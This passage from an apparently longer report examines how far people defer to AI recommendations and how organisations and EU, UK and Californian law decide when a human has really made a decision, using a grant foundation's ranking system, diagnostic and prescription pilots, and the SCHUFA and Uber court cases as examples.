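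Algorithm aversion is not a general rule either. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that lay participants relied more on numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the lay participants did, which reduced their accuracy. In a fact-checking experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, participants also gave AI predictions too little weight.

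These findings conflict less with the Anthropic trial than they seem to. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make errors before they decided whether to use it at all. The analysts were already using an agent, and it could not make a visible error on the four judgement calls because neither option was wrong. If people avoid algorithms because they have seen them make errors, they would have little reason to reject an agent's choices on judgement calls. No experiment described here has tested that directly, but it would explain why people can reject a good forecasting model and still let an agent choose their statistical method.

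### What raises and lowers deference

People seem to defer most when the AI's answer reaches them before they have one of their own, as it did in most of the decisions in the Anthropic trial. The trial gives only modest support for the idea that committing to a view first protects analysts from deferring. Those who had stated a view stayed with the agent's option 94% of the time when it matched and switched to it 60% of the time when it didn't. If the coin had produced equal numbers of matches and mismatches, they would have ended up with the agent's choice in about 77% of cases, not far below the overall 86%. Analysts also chose whether to state a view first, so even this difference may reflect the kind of people who did so.

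People probably also defer more when an AI argues for only one option. The agent in the Anthropic trial rarely gave the argument for the other option, and the misaligned advisers in the PNAS experiment influenced people without special tactics once they had a side to promote. Neither experiment compared one-sided advice with balanced advice, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Dietvorst and his colleagues showed that people defer less to a system after seeing it make errors, and a public scandal may have the same effect. Neither by itself makes people better at judging which advice to accept. Someone who has just seen a system fail may reject its good advice along with its bad, which lowers the acceptance rate (the share of outputs that a reviewer lets stand) but may not raise the catch rate much.

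The findings conflict most sharply on whether expertise makes people less likely to follow the AI. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) likewise reports that data-science experts more often scrutinised an agent's output. But the Greek teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade included those with postgraduate qualifications, those confident with technology and younger teachers. The Transmitter cites a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. IT之家 reports that in the Anthropic trial, none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

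The health-industry portal Gesundheitsindustrie BW quotes a Professor Uhl as saying that medical staff and other professionals are often so convinced of their own abilities that they are too sceptical of AI, while lay people trust it blindly. This is his observation rather than an experimental result, but it agrees with what Logg and her colleagues found among security professionals.

The studies disagree partly because "expertise" can mean years in a job, formal qualifications, skill at the task or confidence with computers. The young, well-qualified teacher and the veteran radiologist are experts in different senses. Small samples also explain some of the disagreement. The radiologists' top group had five members. The Anthropic trial had only 50 analysts, nearly all of whom followed the agent most of the time, so it could detect only a very large difference between novices and veterans.

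The kind of task probably matters more. Experience helps a radiologist because something in the image contradicts the wrong suggestion, and she has learned to see it. An analyst choosing between yield per hectare and yield per dollar has nothing comparable to notice. If this is right, the foundation can expect its senior staff to catch an insolvent applicant ranked second more often than its junior staff. It has much less reason to expect that seniority will make them less likely to follow the AI when choosing between the hospice and the youth orchestra.

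## Choosing which decisions people must keep, and what that costs

People's experience and confidence don't reliably stop an AI from settling a judgement call, so an organisation needs to decide in advance which choices people will keep. It can't sensibly keep them all, because any software that sorts or searches makes small choices. A promise to keep "the important ones" is too vague, because everyone can decide afterwards which those were. To make a usable list, the organisation can split each decision into stages to reveal the choices within it, then sort those choices.

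### Splitting a decision into stages

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing between options, and acting on the choice. Each stage can have its own level of automation. At the lowest level of their scale, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it narrows the options to a few, suggests one, or carries out its suggestion unless a person vetoes it in time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without involving anyone.

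At each stage, the organisation should ask what the AI has already decided by the time a person gets involved. When the foundation gathers information, software turns 400 forms and their attachments into text. If it can't read a scanned budget, that evidence is lost before anyone weighs it. In the analysis, the system estimates how many people each project would help, which largely determines what counts as a good application. The cut to 40 then rejects 360 applications, and staff choose among the rest. Sending the letters leaves little to decide unless the system also writes the feedback, in which case 360 charities receive reasons for their rejection that no person ever had.

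The earlier steps determine how much is left for staff to decide, as in benjosaur's example of the public consultation. A board that looked only at the choosing stage would see staff picking ten winners and might be satisfied without checking those steps.

### Sorting the choices

Whether people should keep a decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, whether there is a right answer to check against, and who must answer for the result. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from the MIT research centre CISR, draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies and similarly sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (stakes and reversibility combined).

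Its main example is the telecoms company One New Zealand, which lets AI agents upgrade customers' plans. Errors there are costly but the right answer is clear, and the company set a rule that customers must never get a wrong price. People still lead decisions about managing power across the network, because these involve trading reliability against cost and customer experience. This scheme requires a person to decide every case when the stakes are high and the right answer is ambiguous, but not because of high stakes alone.

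The briefing describes what executives say they do and doesn't test whether companies that sort decisions this way make better decisions. It does show that the sorting can go out of date. One New Zealand's marketing teams first used agents to draft campaign material, which people could correct before it did any harm, and are now developing campaigns that agents run from end to end. The list therefore needs a review whenever the system gets a new task.

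Stakes and reversibility are worth separating. An expensive mistake that someone notices and corrects the next day may do less harm than a modest one that nobody ever discovers. The foundation's list might look like this:

| Choice | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Checkable answer? | Who answers for it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an applicant is in the region | An eligible charity is shut out | Yes, if it hears why in time | Yes | Grants manager | Software, with a person for complaints |
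| Which criteria the ranking uses | The whole round is skewed | Not until next year | No | Board | People |
| Which 360 applications go no further | A deserving project gets nothing | Rarely, because nobody learns of it | No | Grants manager | People |
| Which 10 applications get money | The money does less good | Only until the foundation pays | No | Board | People |
| Which letter each applicant gets | False hope and embarrassment | Yes, awkwardly | Yes | Grants manager | Software, from a list that people approved |

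The third row is the one that the foundation's present procedure gets wrong.

### What the unread files can hide

Suppose staff who read all 400 applications would have funded ten of them, and the system ranks two of those ten below 40th place. Even with perfect judgement, staff who read only the top 40 can fund at most eight of the ten. Leaving the final choice to people does not correct the system's mistakes in drawing up the shortlist, because they never see the applications it left out.

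The foundation might try to check for such losses by reading 60 of the 360 rejected files at random. That is a lot of work, half as much again as reading the shortlist. The sample misses both lost applications if both are among the 300 files that remain unread. The first is there with probability 300/360, and if it is, the second is there with probability 299/359. The chance of missing both is therefore

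(300 × 299) / (360 × 359) ≈ 0.69.

So about 69% of the time the check would find nothing, and staff might conclude that the ranking was sound. They would have to read 106 files for a better than even chance of finding at least one of the two, and 246 for a 90% chance. Even if the system had dropped all ten of the best applications, a sample of 60 would contain none of them about 16% of the time. These figures also assume that a reader always recognises a winner, which is hard when reading one file in isolation.

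Small samples rarely reveal rare losses, and whether a loss looks rare depends on what it is compared with. Two wrong rejections out of 360 is an error rate of less than 0.6%, but those two applications are 20% of the ten that should have won.

It makes sense for staff to read some files from just below the cut and some from further down. If the ranking is any good, most near-misses will be among the files ranked 41 to 100. But staff who read only those would overlook an application ranked 340th whose budget the software couldn't read.

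If the eleventh- and twelfth-best proposals take the two free places, the foundation's money probably does almost as much good as before, but the two charities lose everything they applied for.

### The case for delegating

At 20 minutes a file, reading the 360 rejected applications would take 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. The foundation might do more good by spending those weeks visiting applicants. A more serious objection to the limits is that keeping decisions with people may make those decisions worse.

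In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The average shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. It also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks such as writing, where there were signs of a gain.

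The pooled experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI systems they tested are now outdated. The pattern may still hold. If human-AI combinations do worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI is the stronger partner, then better systems should increase the number of such tasks, although a comparison across different experiments cannot prove this.

In a later experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) looked for the best way to divide work between people and AI. They paid members of the American public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, with higher pay for accurate answers. Participants could search the web. The AI gave a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

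People classified statements after seeing the AI's probability, x. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right in a share max(x, 1 − x) of cases. People add accuracy where they are right more often than that and reduce it where they are right less often. When the AI was completely unsure, at x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for following the AI. But when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI.

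The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the rest to people. The researchers tested this policy in a second round with new participants.

| Who classified the statements | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI where confident, people elsewhere without its probability | 74.7% |
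| The AI where confident, people elsewhere with its probability | 74.9% |

Requiring people to make every decision, even with the AI's help, lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with the best policy, or 26 more errors per 1,000 statements. The best policy also cut the human time per statement by more than half. It was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so people still contributed to accuracy.

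Participants underused the AI mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgments. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study found the reverse among radiologists, who judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight. Training that helped one group might therefore not help the other.

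The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model without internet access, so its score is weak evidence about current systems. The answer key was also imperfect. When the researchers checked 50 statements by hand, they disagreed with the key on three and could not settle another three. The method's main limitation is that it can estimate V(x) only for cases whose right answer eventually becomes known.

Medical diagnosis often meets that condition, and the gap there can be much larger. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied an October 2026 study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis like a panel of doctors. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians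 correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that they worked alone and that the specialists or teams who normally handle such difficult cases did not take part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation does not establish what happens to patients, and Microsoft has arranged a study at a Boston hospital to find out.

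The study also compared the system with physicians, not with physicians reviewing its answers. How much such a review would help depends on how often physicians are right in the 17 of 100 hard cases that the system gets wrong, and on whether they can recognize those cases. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. If a hospital promised that a generalist's own diagnosis would settle every hard case, and the simulated scores held up in practice, 47 more patients in every 100 would get a wrong diagnosis.

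### What accuracy leaves out

A person can be accountable for an AI's work without making each decision. At One New Zealand, every AI agent has a named owner in the business who answers for its results without having to approve each action. The need for accountability, which defenders of human decisions often cite, is therefore not enough on its own to justify keeping a decision human.

Accountability can also fall on a person who had little control. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant) describes a 2023 Californian case in which jurors did not find Tesla's driver-assistance system at fault for a fatal crash, because drivers knew they had to keep full control of the car. The driver had formal authority, but partial automation can make drivers complacent.

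A better version of the argument concerns reasons rather than blame. The owner of the foundation's ranking system can apologise for it, compensate people and get it fixed, but she can't tell a charity why the foundation rejected its application if nobody formed a view of it. If the foundation believes it owes applicants a reason, someone has to read their applications.

The accuracy argument doesn't apply to judgement calls, because they have no right answer. Delegating them can still save time, and it may make treatment more consistent, since two tired readers can easily score similar applications differently. But the foundation could get much of that consistency by writing down its criteria and having two people score each file, while still setting its own priorities.

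Another problem arises only when many organisations use the same model. Suppose a good charity applies to five foundations, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of good applications. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the charity is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five make the same mistakes because they use the same system, the chance is 20%. Each foundation's error rate is still 20%, so none of them could discover the problem by measuring its own results.

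In a 2021 paper, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that relying on the same algorithm can make everyone worse off. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each does better individually by switching to a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own staff. Once both have switched, they can make worse hires overall than if both had relied on their less accurate but independent staff. The result does not show how often this happens. People who assess candidates also share prejudices, particularly if they went to the same universities, so their mistakes are not fully independent.

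Finally, the people affected may have a claim to human attention that doesn't depend on accuracy. An applicant might accept a higher chance of a wrong answer in return for being heard by a person. An organisation can respect this claim by offering human review on request, without having people decide every case. Utah did this in a pilot that lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician, and the system must pass complex cases to one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

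If 30 of the foundation's 360 rejected applicants asked for a human reading, the readings would take ten hours instead of 120. But the applicants who ask won't necessarily be the ones the system misjudged. A large charity with a professional fundraiser will probably know how to appeal, while a village club may assume the answer is final.

The strength of these replies depends on the choice. They do little to justify having a person decide whether a postcode lies in the region, and they are weaker where a system has a long, checkable record of being right. They are strongest for choices like the cut at 40, where there is no right answer to check against and the people who lose out get no explanation.

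### Withholding the AI's help

Umang Bhatt and Holli Sargeant propose "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation uses AI in some situations but deliberately withdraws it in others, leaving people to decide unaided. The organisation builds the rule into the software, so staff don't have to remember a policy while they are busy.

The rule can depend on the case, the user or the task. The system might show no output when an input is unlike anything in its training data, or when its uncertainty is high. A junior doctor may benefit from help that a senior one doesn't need. A law firm might allow a chatbot for internal research but not for dealing with clients.

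The rule can also vary in strength. Bhatt and Sargeant's options include barring access to the system, warning people that it is unreliable in a given case, and prompting them to look at its output. Where the law demands real human involvement in a decision, they think the organisation would have to bar access. They also warn that the people setting the rule may have different priorities. For example, a hospital may favour more use of AI for efficiency, while an insurer may worry about the cost.

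They propose this but don't report a trial of it. The fact-checking experiment offers some indirect support. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, hiding its probability from people lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If that holds elsewhere, an organisation could give people the uncertain cases without any AI output, so they couldn't defer to it, with little loss of accuracy.

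The rule's weakness is that it relies on the system to detect when it is likely to be wrong, so a confident error would never trigger it. Agarwal and his colleagues could calibrate their AI because they had tens of thousands of statements with known answers.

At the foundation, resignation could mean sending every unusual application straight to staff without a score. Suppose the system sets aside 50 that are unlike any in past rounds. Staff would then read 90 files instead of 40, and would find both lost applications if they were among the 50. If the two were ordinary-looking proposals that the system had misjudged, the extra reading would not help. The foundation could also hide the rank order within the top 40, which would stop staff from deferring to it but would not help applications below the cut.

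### Loosening review in stages

The other intermediate design starts with close human control and relaxes it as the system is shown to work well. Utah began a one-year pilot of this kind in October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose AI issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. The system can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

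A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, instead reports that two physicians approve each early prescription and that the final sample is 10% a month. It adds that physicians continue to review every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

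These conditions are sensible, but meeting them would prove less than it might seem to. The physicians in the first stage are approving prescriptions that the AI has already written, so some of their agreement could be deference. Nolla also reported before the pilot that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, which is already above the 95% mark. And even if none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 in 1,000.

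The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs. The company therefore has a financial reason to be careful even after physicians stop reviewing every case.

In Utah's Doctronic pilot, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot in April 2026, about three months after it began. The state defended its safeguards, and by October it had added three more AI pilots, including Nolla's.

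By the last stage of such a scheme, the AI makes the individual decisions and the organisation audits them. That may be a good arrangement for mild acne, where the treatments are well understood and patients notice when their skin gets worse. But the organisation can no longer truthfully promise that people make every decision.

The foundation could copy the first stage by having staff read all 400 applications for a year while the system ranks them out of sight, then checking how many of the ten winners the system had placed below 40. But ten winners are too few to show that the ranking is reliable. Even if all ten appeared in the system's top 40, the ranking could still plausibly be missing as many as 26% of deserving applications, and three perfect years would only lower that figure to about 10%. The foundation would also have little warning that it had relaxed too soon once staff stopped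 reading every application, because rejected charities don't report mistakes the way patients report side effects.

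## What the law requires of the person who decides

European law gives people extra rights when a machine alone decides something important about them, so regulators and courts have had to work out when a person's part in a decision is real enough to count. The foundation faces the same question with its promise. Data protection law doesn't cover the foundation's grants, because it protects individuals and the applicants are charities, but it could apply if the foundation also gave bursaries to students. Anyone drafting a voluntary promise can borrow the law's tests even where the law doesn't apply.

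### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

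Under joint guidance that the EU's data protection regulators finalised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person just clicks "approve", so an organisation can't avoid these rules by paying someone to do that. The regulators require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

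The guidance deals well with a reviewer who can't change anything or never looks. It is less clear about a competent loan officer who has full authority, opens each file and then goes along with the credit score every time.

### How a credit score became a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered how heavily lenders rely on scores. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that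 it only informed its customers, who made the actual decisions. The foundation could say the same about its ranking.

The court considered the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. The first is that there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay. The second is that the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was easy to establish because software produced the score. The third is that the decision must significantly affect the person. Here the court relied on the German court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

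It concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, even though a bank makes the final decision. Article 22 then prohibits the calculation unless an exception applies.

The court ruled this way mainly because the opposite answer would leave a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's work would be mere preparation, and OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the logic behind the score. She could not get an explanation from the bank either, because the bank generally doesn't know how the score is produced.

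The bank employee who signs the refusal is deferring to the score, but the court treated the result as offloading. It placed the decision at the earlier point where the outcome was all but fixed, without considering what she was thinking when she signed. By the same reasoning, if staff always fund the system's top ten, the ranking is the decision and the staff only carry it out when they sign.

This approach avoids having to work out what staff were thinking, but a pattern of refusals can't show whether a bank's staff assess every applicant and agree with the score or simply follow it. The CJEU did not have to decide between the two, because the question put to it already assumed that lenders draw "strongly" on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes how much the ruling depends on that description.

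The court also did not say what share of cases counts as "almost all". MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the effect of a score depends mainly on how lenders behave, and that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case. Suppose one lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 60. SCHUFA's calculation would probably count as a decision for the first lender's applicants but might not for the second's, even though it was the same for both.

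The court's reasoning also fits best when one company produces the score and another uses it. An organisation that ranks its own applicants can't say that somebody else knows how the ranking works, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. The older question of whether the reviewer had any real part in the decision then matters more.

### What Uber's reviewers did

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work through the app. The drivers wanted to see the data and reasoning behind the deactivations, and part of their claim depended on whether these were automated decisions.

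The Amsterdam district court had already ruled both ways on Uber's deactivations. In February 2021 it declared some of them automated, according to Leiden University lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), but that was a default judgment, given without a defence from Uber. In March, in a case that Uber did contest, the court accepted Uber's procedure as human intervention. The procedure required two employees of Uber's risk team to agree before a deactivation, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*.

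On appeal, Uber said that members of its risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a purely symbolic act, according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and had then decided on the basis of that conversation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* says the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

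If two people must agree but both simply accept the software's fraud signal, the second person adds no protection.

Uber lost on this point because it had to prove that its reviewers in Kraków had done meaningful work. The court did not find that nobody had looked at the files, and the reviewers may have worked carefully but left little trace of it. Placing the burden of proof on Uber seems right, since a driver in Amsterdam cannot find out what happened in an office in Poland. A drafter could copy this rule by requiring the organisation to prove that a person made the decision. The court also largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms worked, as Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*.

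In a later collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a claimants' organisation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention.

### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires organisations to enable people to oversee the system, whereas Article 22 concerns whether a person made the decision. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The list of high-risk uses does not include ranking charities for private grants.

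Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes enabling overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months.

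Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, as far as they know, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will do much good in its present form. Only the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, has an explicit duty about automation bias. But the bias occurs at the deployer, where it also depends on workload, tiredness, training, task difficulty and whether anyone holds the reviewer to account. The provider can't control most of these.

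They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely a duty to notify. Suppose a hiring system displays a warning not to rely too much on its scores, and a recruiter has four hours to get through 300 applications. She may be fully aware of automation bias, but she has only 48 seconds for each applicant. Giving her fewer applications could help without making her more aware of the bias, but the wording of Article 14 does not require that.

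Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading the two articles together, so that "competence, training and support" in Article 26 would oblige deployers to address whichever causes of the bias they control. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, and a deployer who wants to do the minimum will presumably argue that it imposes no such duty.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that, by singling out automation bias, the Act may encourage providers to build systems that make people doubt good outputs. The extra errors would then harm the deployer and the people it decides about. The fact-checking experiment strengthens this worry, because people in it lost accuracy by trusting themselves too much. But in the legislators' defence, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred some human error to shifting decision-making power to machines.

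Their objection about proof is harder to answer, because awareness is a state of mind and one can rarely tell from a single decision that automation bias influenced it. Psychologists establish the bias through experiments on many decisions, which would usually cost too much in a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could study working conditions and check time stamps for signs that reviewers were not paying attention.

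Even then, the experts may not agree on what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from other researchers, in which a provider regards its hiring system as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so whether the reviewer should have objected is a matter of judgement.

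The two courts avoided this difficulty. The CJEU relied on a pattern across many loan applications, and the Amsterdam court made the company prove its case, so neither needed proof that a particular employee was biased on a particular day. A drafter who wants a promise that outsiders can enforce would do better to copy either court's approach than the AI Act's duty of awareness.

A deployer that complies with the AI Act may still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this can happen when the system's output determines the results, even if the deployer has trained its reviewers, warned them about automation bias and given them full authority.

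### What applies in December 2026

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law the European Union adopted in July, postponed them. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
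|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: limits and safeguards for solely automated decisions | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 4: measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

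The duty in the second row used to be stricter. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Now they need only support its development, and the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

Under the same regulation, a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the new dates falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer could therefore start using a hiring system in November 2027, make no significant changes to its design, and never come under Article 14 or 26.

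For now, Article 22 is the main EU rule on whether a person really decided, and the one that courts have tested.

### The British and Californian definitions

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify.

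It also lets British organisations automate significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, unless sensitive data such as health records are involved. They must still tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

California's privacy agency wrote a more detailed test into rules that it finalised in 2025. They cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A human reviewer takes a decision outside the definition only by meeting three conditions:

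- knowing how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviewing and analysing the output and any other relevant information
- having the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This definition is the easiest to turn into an internal rule because a manager can check each part. But it barely addresses deference. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the agency dropped that part.

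Suppose a loan officer understands the score, reads every file, has full authority and refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants. In California she has probably made human decisions. After SCHUFA, an EU court could well hold that the score determined the outcome. The British answer is uncertain, because she was involved but the decisions relied mostly on profiling. California looks at what the reviewer does, while the CJEU looks at how closely the outcomes follow the score. An organisation concerned about deference needs to check both, since a reviewer can follow every required step and still never depart from the score.

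### The reward for claiming a human role

All these tests have a threshold, and an organisation that can say a person decided has fewer duties. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the result to greenwashing, because companies mention a human in the loop to make a system look safe without explaining what the human does. Their example is a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which gave companies a reason to do this by excluding systems in which a human played a role.

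The GDPR's rules on using personal data lawfully, fairly and accurately continue to apply once a human is involved, although Wilson and his colleagues also suggest that people then lose all GDPR protection. People can still lose the safeguards of Article 22 and, with them, the explanation of the system's logic that OQ wanted.

A lender with 10,000 loan applications a year would need 83 hours of staff time for a person to glance at each one for 30 seconds, and 3,333 hours for a person to spend 20 minutes on each. If a regulator can't tell the two apart, the lender can pay for the glance and claim the legal benefit of the careful review at a fortieth of the cost. Stricter definitions of human review would prevent this only if someone checks that lenders meet them.

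*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should instead start by presuming that the decision is automated and add effective oversight accordingly. The paper comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It expressly offers no legal interpretation, so the suggestion is not binding, but it fits the reasoning in SCHUFA.

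The EDPS also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and others. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the role. An organisation cannot confirm the last two from a job description alone. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Heavy workloads and poor training made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients had targets that rewarded volume, and many sent notices without a proper review.

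Reviewers who have enough time can still have the wrong aims. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce discrimination, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. They may have been exercising their own judgement, as the law requires, but this did not protect the applicants.

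A voluntary promise can avoid much of the incentive to pretend that a person made the decision, because its safeguards don't have to depend on whether one did. The foundation could give every rejected applicant a reason and a human reading on request, whether or not staff had decided the case the first time. Its managers then couldn't avoid the safeguards by calling a quick look at an application a decision.

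## Writing the commitment so that it can be kept

A promise that staff make every funding decision doesn't require them to do anything specific, and nobody could identify when they broke it. Outsiders can check a commitment only if it prohibits a specific act and leaves a record that would show that act. Published AI policies differ widely on both requirements, and on whether they forbid offloading, deferring or both.

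### General principles

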